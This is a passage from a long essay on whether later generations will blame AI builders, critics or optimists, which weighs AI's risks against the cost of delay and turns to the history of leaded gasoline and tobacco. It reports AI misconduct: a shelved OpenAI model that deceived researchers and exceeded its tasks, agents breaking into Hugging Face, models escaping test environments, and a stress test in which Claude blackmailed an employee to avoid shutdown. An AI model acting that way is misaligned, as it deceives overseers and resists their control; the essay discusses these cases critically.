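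The same story also supports the critics' case. Anthropic held Claude back partly because it believed a release could make others hurry. If that was true of a small start-up in 2022, it is surely true of the company many people think is winning in late 2026. This makes it awkward to hold all three premises at once, because a company with enough influence to make its rivals more careful probably has enough to make them faster too. If it does, its departure would relieve some of the pressure on them to hurry.

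Some critics object to work that Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. The method may be simple, but someone had to show that it worked. These critics think the founders sped up the whole field by more than their later safety research can make up for.

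Amodei answers that safety researchers need strong models to study. When people called for a pause in 2023, he writes, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research and says a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer for laboratory work, but Amodei also says that more time would let the public deliberate about AI, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too.

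### What the companies have done

If later generations will blame silence and carelessness, the builders' main evidence in their defense is their conduct in 2026. The most expensive example is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on September 28, not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October, and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it fell short of the company's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI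 cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

A company that only pretended to care about safety would probably have released the model. Still, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new model to sell. Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving a model also doesn't answer Häggström's objection that testing it may already be dangerous.

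Both companies have also agreed to work with outside evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who have continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company is keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

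Embedded evaluators answer the charge that the public has only the companies' word for what happens inside them. But the evaluators only check and report, and the companies still decide what to launch and which evaluators to admit. The UK government's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

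Anthropic has published unflattering findings about its own models. In one stress test, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and learned that an employee named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. Nearly all the rival models Anthropic tested did the same, and Claude stopped after Anthropic made some changes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Some critics call such disclosures "safety theater". Amodei replied that people can already verify some of Anthropic's claims, and that the rest will depend on the future.

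OpenAI does less well by the cigarette standard. In September Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. "We're not alone in this", Ball added. OpenAI was working on one, but its agents had already broken into another company's systems.

Finally, the builders have asked governments for rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that independent testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would eliminate freely available models. Amodei says Anthropic has backed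 policies that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). The state laws Anthropic supported in California and New York do exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The industry's money goes to both sides of the fight over regulation, however. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Because some of the industry's investors pay to fight rules, it is hard to credit the industry as a whole with asking for them.

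### The China argument

The American government defends the race by pointing to China, much as Cold War officials pointed to the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this argument came after the companies were founded. The dates support them, since OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and by Amodei's own account no Chinese company had matched the American ones until DeepSeek did. So for most of its history, the race was among American companies.

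The builders can reply that an argument may be sound even if they adopted it late. Amodei also says that he and his colleagues saw around 2020 that AI would probably matter for national security. If Chinese companies would now overtake a cautious America, that is a reason to be wary of stopping, whatever anyone thought in 2021. The timing matters more for blame than for policy, because people who took up a justification only after acting cannot claim that it was why they acted.

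The China argument also justifies less speed than people often think. Amodei wants democracies to build up a lead over China and then "spend" it on more careful work. A country with a one-year lead could slow down for several months and still be ahead. Competition with China may therefore be a reason for the United States not to stop for long, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI must race each other. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies.

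Nobody knows whether China would accept limits. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But in the essay setting out that plan, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling. Any government would object to a slowdown plan that also kept it behind, so Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit that bound both countries equally.

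### Every competitor can say the same

OpenAI began with a promise to build AI responsibly. Amodei and others left because they thought its leaders were not taking that promise seriously, and they founded Anthropic. Their reasons may have been excellent, but they added another company to the race. Someone at Anthropic who lost faith in the company could make the same case for founding another.

Every company can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but they cannot all be right. The builders answer that some of them may be, just as good drivers are right to think they drive well even though many bad drivers think the same. Amodei calls the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. That comparison is a fair way to settle the matter if someone other than OpenAI and Anthropic judges the result.

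A company that sincerely relies on the race defence should also welcome a rule that binds all its rivals, because the rule removes its reason for racing. The leading companies pass part of this test. Amodei wants the companies to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes that difficult, and Altman backed a voluntary slowdown in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). But neither has asked for a binding halt. Amodei considers a halt undesirable as well as infeasible, and the race defence cannot support the claim that it is undesirable. If everyone could stop together, the case for going on would have to rest on the benefits of AI and on the builders' confidence that they can make it safe. MIRI thinks that confidence is badly misplaced.

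### Warning people who cannot refuse

Suppose your neighbor stores explosives in the cellar under both your apartments and tells you about it. Telling you is better than keeping it secret, since you can now call the police, but it does not give your neighbor the right to keep the explosives there.

Disclosing the risk of an AI catastrophe does less for the public than disclosing the risks of smoking would have done for smokers, who could have quit. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. When Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked who had elected Amodei and Altman to make decisions about AI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people were making them, and gave this as one reason he had always favored regulation.

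The builders say they warn the public so that governments can act, and they do not treat the warnings as permission to build. That is a respectable answer, though no law had followed by early December.

Amodei also hopes to earn the public's trust with results. In August he wrote that advertisements promising a cure for cancer would not persuade anyone, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said the most accurate criticism of the industry is that it has not yet delivered on its big promises. A cure would make many people glad that the companies had stayed in the race, but it would not mean that anyone had agreed to the risk beforehand.

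## The case that later generations will blame delay or forget the alarm

The critics and the builders both take the danger from AI seriously, so they expect later generations to do the same. Two other groups disagree. One thinks AI will save so many lives that later generations will condemn whoever slowed it down. The other rejects that expectation and thinks AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, and that the fear of extinction will look like a distraction from harm AI was already doing.

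### Is slowing AI a kind of killing?

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that could have been prevented by an AI that was never built "a form of murder" (Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*). By that standard, Amodei and Altman would share the blame for such deaths because they called for a slower pace in September 2026.

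A legislator who votes for a pause does not want anyone to die, so "murder" is the wrong word. The legislator is more like a drug regulator who takes an extra year to approve a medicine that works, while some patients die waiting. We would not call the regulator a murderer, but we would want a good reason for the delay. Whether delaying AI deserves blame likewise depends on what the delay achieves.

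### What a year's delay has to achieve

About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and extinction would cost 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

60,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0073,

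or about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.3% would be enough.

How hard that is depends on the starting risk. At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the extra year has to remove about one-fourteenth of the danger, and at Aaronson's 2%, more than a third. For someone who puts the total risk below 0.7%, even removing all of it would not make up for a year of delay by this measure.

The calculation assumes that AI would stop every death on the day it arrives, which is extremely generous to the case for speed. No technology will immediately end deaths from car crashes, wars, or malaria in places that lack bed nets, and new drugs need trials, factories and doctors. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, the break-even point would fall to 0.07 points.

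The sum also counts every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if the people AI saves live very long lives. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing 600 million years of life. Extinction would mean losing about 328 billion, assuming people alive now have 40 years left on average. A year's delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points.

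However, the sum also omits factors that would strengthen the case against delay. It leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve without saving a life. It also doesn't account for whether a delay would make anyone safer. If one country stopped and the others carried on as before, people would suffer the harms of delay and gain nothing.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mostly favors speed, which surprised many readers. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as people often do. He points out that 170,000 people already die every day.

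Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

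which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks, because few people propose never building superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see it built eventually. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year while people keep dying. He finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

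Bostrom's model turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Real death rates rise steeply with age, and fewer than 0.8% of people die in a given year, so the model makes the first year of waiting more than three times as deadly as it would really be. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile at a 2.5% death rate only if the risk starts above about 19%. At the real death rate, the threshold is about 6%. Hubinger's 10% falls between the two, so the choice of death rate could decide whether to go ahead at once.

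Bostrom wants developers to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach his paper sums up in the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could finally study the system itself. The pause that Amodei wants Congress to require is similar in spirit. Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even this careful case for speed does not support the idea that all slowing down is murder.

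The case for a long delay is weaker for people who are old, sick or poor, who generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. An 80-year-old with heart disease is unlikely to survive a two-decade wait for safer AI, while a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country probably would. Old, sick and poor people also have little say in the debate.

But they have little say in the launch either. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". A patient who chooses surgery risks only one life, whereas a launch would be like a few surgeons operating on everybody, including the healthy. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse in disbelief if offered a lifespan of a thousand years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. That is a guess, but so is the assumption in Bostrom's model that people want as many expected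 years as possible.

Adding up expected years also raises a moral problem. Bostrom allows that the risk in the formula could stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. In that case, by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for slightly more than 1,400 years, a trade almost nobody would accept.

Builders' interests also differ from everyone else's. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a few percent of risk, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries may honestly believe the odds are acceptable and still be choosing for reasons other people don't share.

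### Counting people who are not yet alive

All of this leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work made them central, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he had originally planned to include their perspective, which would need to be considered before deciding what is best overall.

Including them changes the answer completely. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, as in Häggström's example, then a year's delay that costs 60 million lives breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

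60,000,000 ÷ 10<sup>16</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>,

or six chances in a billion. On that count, a delay of centuries could be worthwhile. This is the usual case for delay among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that the case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. An asteroid that killed everyone would end all future well-being on Earth, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization of its own, full of beings whose lives were worth living. To show that this would be a loss, a utilitarian would have to argue that the AIs would not be conscious, or that their goals would lead to less well-being than ours. Barnett thinks advocates of delay seldom make that argument and instead rely on a preference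 for the human species.

Barnett still regards extinction as a disaster for the people it would kill. But if we should avoid it for the sake of people alive now, then the cures they would miss through delay count too. Barnett thinks this favors speed for anyone who considers the risk fairly low, such as below 15%.

The argument is a good challenge to people who multiply by 10<sup>16</sup> future people without asking who they would be, but it is much weaker against everyone else. Nobody has shown that AIs would have well-being, and total uncertainty about an AI civilization is a poor reason to hand it the planet. Most of us are not strict utilitarians and can reasonably want our grandchildren to exist. If the risk is 10%, counting only people alive today is also enough to justify a year's delay that removes one-fourteenth of that risk.

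### The critics' reply on cures

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false choice. They think it would be a great tragedy if people never built smarter minds, and they want to take the time to do it properly. They write that people would die because of delay, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people".

That reply works only if the risk is about as high as they think. If the risk is 10%, superintelligence is far more likely to save a sick person than to kill them. Their other replies don't depend on the odds. Medical research will continue without superintelligence, and AI systems built for narrow scientific tasks can speed it up. Newport similarly argues that the AI behind Nobel-winning work on proteins has little to do with large language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI research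 in general. Delay would therefore cause fewer than 60 million deaths a year, though nobody can say how many fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them, but nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, and few families would find much comfort in the idea.

They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put in danger for a possible cure. Andreessen could equally ask whether anyone has consulted the sick and dying about waiting longer for one.

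In hindsight, people have condemned some delays and praised others. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors in a Vienna maternity ward could prevent most deaths from childbed fever by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues rejected this available remedy, and we now think badly of them. But Frances Kelsey, the American official who held up approval of thalidomide, asked for evidence of safety that its makers could not supply, and she became a national hero when the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects.

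Slowing AI in 2026 looks more like Kelsey's choice, since the cures don't exist yet and the developers themselves say they cannot guarantee safety. But if AI were reliably curing cancers and a government still kept it off the market, the comparison with Semmelweis's colleagues would be fair. Bostrom has a similar worry, that a brief pause could become a permanent ban after the reasons for it have gone.

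The rapid progress of 2026 strengthens both sides of this argument. Stronger models bring the danger closer, but they also make great medical benefits more believable and bring them closer, so a year of delay may do more harm than it seemed to in 2023.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. They complain that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant.

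Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will adopt AI more slowly than researchers improve it. Researchers can invent a better method in months, but companies then have to turn it into useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, leaving time to notice problems and correct them.

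In *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes a passage in which they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They still discuss accidents, misuse, arms races and misaligned systems, but their main remedy is resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, for example by improving computer security.

Better models do not refute this view. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the essay surged. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, because the argument had never depended on any one release. That is consistent, but it makes it hard to know what would count against the view, since by the same reasoning even an astonishing model would not.

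Events inside the AI companies in 2026 are a more serious problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them as a product. Hospitals and banks may be slow to adopt AI, but that doesn't protect anyone from a laboratory accident. The AI companies have also been quick to adopt their own models. If these models are speeding up AI research, as Amodei says, then the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is missing where it matters most.

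The break-in did little damage, though, and one could read it as an ordinary industrial accident that a resilient society can handle. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes a weaker position. It argued that language models "have no ability to act in the world", which the agents at Hugging Face disproved. Its better argument is that markets and societies are too complicated for any intelligence to predict and control. That may limit what a superintelligence could achieve, but it could still do harm without predicting or controlling the economy.

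### A distraction from present harm

In May 2023, on the day Amodei, Altman and others published their one-sentence warning about extinction, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They agreed that extinction would be terrible but denied that preventing it was among the world's most urgent tasks. They argued that a malicious or careless person using AI could do the same harms much sooner than a rogue machine. They also said that AI was already harming people and would worsen inequality, and that the executives warning about extinction were well placed to gain power from the rules they proposed. On this view, the alarm will later look bad because it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

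The argument depended on Lazar and colleagues' view that most of the signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off". They wrote that if the signatories did think existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry's leaders should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to governments.

In 2026 this condition looks much closer to being met. Hubinger and Amodei are warning about systems that Anthropic may soon build, though they do not say that today's released models could cause extinction. People once used this argument as a reason to worry less about extinction, but it has become a reason to condemn the companies for continuing.

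The charge of distraction has also weakened, because some remedies, such as independent audits and rules for reporting incidents, would help with both ordinary harm and catastrophic risk. But legislators have limited time, and a law designed to stop a superintelligence may do nothing for a worker whom an algorithm has unfairly rejected.

### Newport's middle position

Newport agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about superintelligence but expects much more blame for the companies. He thinks superintelligence still requires many technical breakthroughs, and that the companies did harm by believing in it anyway. In the Hugging Face case, he compares OpenAI to a company that sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping one will win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if this continues, and wants governments to intervene.

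A reader replied in the essay's comments that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it completely by September. Another answered that such tests measure something narrower than intelligence. The speed of progress is a good reason to doubt any confident claim that the missing breakthroughs are far away, though it does not prove that superintelligence is possible. The first reader also mentioned that models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped from test environments. If those escapes happened, Newport's explanation that OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually obsessed with superintelligence is incomplete.

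Newport's position shows that later generations could condemn the race even if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary. They would condemn it as people condemn a company that cuts corners and causes a string of accidents, without considering extinction.

### Would anyone remember the alarm?

Andreessen has a harsher forecast for the people who raised the alarm. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reports that in June 2023 he described their "hysterical fear and paranoia" and likened it to a moral panic. People usually remember moral panics with embarrassment. The columnist Andrew Sharp was more sympathetic in September 2026, calling anxiety about AI rational in *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), but he described the preceding ten days of public argument as "absurd and irresponsible".

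The historian Rutger Bregman used to laugh along with the sceptics. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that they have been wrong about AI for a decade, that the people who sounded insane have been right, and that the world is now five months ahead of those people's scariest predictions. This is a strong point against critics who called AI a hoax and said it would stop improving, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not say that. A good record of predicting what models can do is also not a record of predicting extinction, which nobody can have.

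If no catastrophe happens, people may well conclude that the alarm was foolish, as many did about the year 2000 computer bug. They could easily be wrong, because a 10% risk of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of none, and the warnings might have helped prevent one. But people do judge warnings by what happens afterwards, and Bostrom lists this among the ways that calls for a pause could backfire. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing happens, the people who gave them will be less credible the next time.

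## Leaded gasoline and cigarettes: what was known and hidden

In the 1920s several of America's leading doctors warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the country. Nothing obvious happened for decades, and people forgot the warnings. None of the lawyers who went to court over leaded gasoline in 1974 knew about the dispute, according to Kovarik (2005) in *Ethyl*. The doctors had been right, and most people who know the story now blame the companies.

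How much blame the makers of leaded gasoline deserve depends on what they knew when they started selling it, what they told the public, and whether they could have sold something else. The same questions apply to cigarette makers and to the AI companies that critics compare with both.

### A penny's worth per gallon

Early car engines often knocked because some of the fuel exploded on its own instead of burning smoothly. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of gasoline, a penny's worth, stopped the knocking. Midgley calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year from it. His boss, Charles Kettering, named the product "ethyl", and the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

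Lead was already well known to be poisonous. Roman writers had described its effects on workers, and before sales began, scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned Midgley and Kettering about putting it into gasoline. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had studied tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, Midgley answered that the company had considered it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". GM began selling leaded gasoline about a month later, in February 1923.

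In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms, as Rosner and Markowitz write in *A 'Gift of God'?* Workers had also died at GM's plant in Ohio and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. Historians' counts range from 13 to 19 deaths across the three sites. A Standard Oil supervisor suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed careless workers. To show that tetraethyl lead was safe, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters, though he had gone to Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

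GM had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test whether exhaust from leaded gasoline harmed animals. The bureau agreed not to issue its usual press reports, and some of its staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case they leaked to newspapers. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, had won the right to approve anything the bureau published on the subject. The day after the fifth man died, the bureau announced that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead poisoning at work, objected that the testers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and free of lead dust.

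### Robert Kehoe's rule

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline after the deaths, and on May 20, 1925, the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington to decide what to do. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had refused to study it for GM because he would not have had enough freedom in the research. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. Leaded fuel made up about 90% of American gasoline between 1930 and 1976.

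Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired the year before, then promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment" if anyone could show that it was an actual hazard to the public. He said they would not give up something so useful because of mere opinions.

This sounded reasonable, but it put the whole burden of proof on the critics. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that the rule suited the Ethyl Corporation either way, because the company was right to sell leaded gasoline if it was harmless and could go on selling it for the decades it would take to prove it harmful. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which nobody could sell such a substance "until it is proved harmless".

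Most public health officials at the time sided with Kehoe on this. The president of the American Public Health Association said that nothing in the death statistics of large cities would justify a ban. Henderson and Hamilton were in the minority, so the companies were not simply ignoring a consensus of experts.

The industry had a fair point that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, and one of its representatives was still making it in 1975. Häggström grants the same about AI when he says that a tolerable risk cannot be zero. But Henderson and Hamilton's case did not depend on proof of absolute safety. They already knew that lead was poisonous and built up in the body, and the only open question was whether the dose from car exhaust was large enough to matter. That is a much stronger reason to demand tests first than a general worry about new things.

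The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months they studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also relied on a company laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. An engine collects lead at first, but after that nearly all of it comes out of the exhaust, so the test greatly understated the danger to people on the street.

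The committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease its short study could not detect, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to leave the research to the industry. Lead companies built Kehoe a laboratory and paid nearly all of his salary, and for about forty years he and his colleagues produced most of the research on whether lead was safe.

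### The fuel Midgley already knew about

The companies' main defense in 1925 was that they had no substitute. Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would prevent engine knock. Hamilton told Kettering that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline and called him "nothing but a murderer".

GM's own papers support what she said about substitutes. Kettering and Midgley had studied ethyl alcohol (ethanol) since 1916, and in a 1922 internal memo Midgley called it "the fuel of the future". A few months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that Standard Oil's blend of gasoline and benzene prevented knocking at least as well as leaded gasoline. Kovarik concludes that the people who claimed there was no alternative knew this was untrue.

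Lead was much cheaper, however. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel to do what a few grams of lead did. The companies could truthfully have said that every substitute would cost drivers more, and let the public decide whether the saving was worth the risk. Instead they said that no substitute existed, which kept people from making that choice.

### Measuring the damage

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and found how little lead there was in nature. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had assumed that lead in the blood was normal because everyone had it, but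 Patterson argued that it was only typical, because everyone had breathed the same pollution.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998), Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute over the article, and trustees of his institute tried to have him fired. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive" and saw no evidence of danger.

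Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, then looked for harm in children who did not seem ill. He and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which retain lead from past exposure, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for differences in family background. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, scientists had no convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduced IQ until 1979. Researchers connected with the industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, but official inquiries cleared him.

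The US government was already cutting the lead in gasoline by then, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that automakers began fitting to new cars in 1975 to clean the exhaust. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also issued limits on health grounds in December 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation sued to stop them. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits, ending Kehoe's rule in American law after half a century. The court ruled that the law was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm first.

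Refiners had removed almost all the lead by 1986. Poorer countries kept using it much longer, and Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

### Gasoline's share of the harm

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each, and that those born in the late 1960s had lost an average of 5.9. They used national surveys of lead in children's blood from 1976 onward. For the years before such surveys existed, they estimated blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline Americans bought. They then calculated the IQ loss using the link between lead and IQ found in studies from several countries.

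That total also includes losses from lead in paint and pipes, but gasoline probably accounts for most of it because it was the dominant source of lead from the 1940s to the late 1980s. Losing a couple of IQ points would make little difference to most people, but the nearly 3 million children born between 1966 and 1975 who had the most lead in their blood lost 7.4 points on average.

Estimates of deaths need the same care. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that banning leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Other estimates cover lead from every source. *Lead exposure a far bigger risk to heart health than realised* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports an estimate of 3.5 million deaths in 2023. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported another estimate that attributes 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke to lead in 2019, over six times an earlier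 estimate for the same year. Researchers' estimates differ too much for any of these numbers to be treated as settled.

Not all of these deaths are due to Midgley's invention. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that about 85% of the lead produced today goes into batteries, which workers in poorer countries often recycle unsafely. Coal and paint also release lead. Gasoline still contributes because cars released more than nine million tonnes of lead, much of which remains in the soil.

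### Why people condemn leaded gasoline

The harm from leaded gasoline is large enough to explain why people think selling it was wrong, but historians do not blame everyone who contributed to that harm equally. Rosner and Markowitz fault the 1926 committee for agreeing to a quick study that could not answer the question, but stress that its members had asked for more research. They are much harder on Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who advised a workers' group on lead while also working for the Ethyl Corporation. Hayhurst wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* reporting "complete safety". Rosner (2026) recalls that the journal's editors essentially apologized when they learned about this sixty years later. Both the committee and Hayhurst helped keep lead in gasoline, but Hayhurst has the worse reputation because he deceived people.

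Some condemnation doesn't depend on deception, though. In the editorial that served as the journal's apology, the public health professor David Ozonoff wrote that enough was "known about the dangers of lead" to have prevented the harm at the time. Type Investigations (2000) charged that the companies "put lead, a known poison, into gasoline, for profit". *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* blames society in general for adopting a promising technology "without heed to its possible consequences", a charge of recklessness that the companies would still face if they had published every memo.

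Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and other pollutants, so he is not a neutral source. But his account of who paid whom rests on letters in the National Archives, which anyone can check.

### What the cigarette makers knew

In 1950, American and British researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found it in American hospitals. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 similar male patients without it, and found 2 nonsmokers in the first group and 27 in the second. In late 1953, Wynder and Graham reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had caused cancer.

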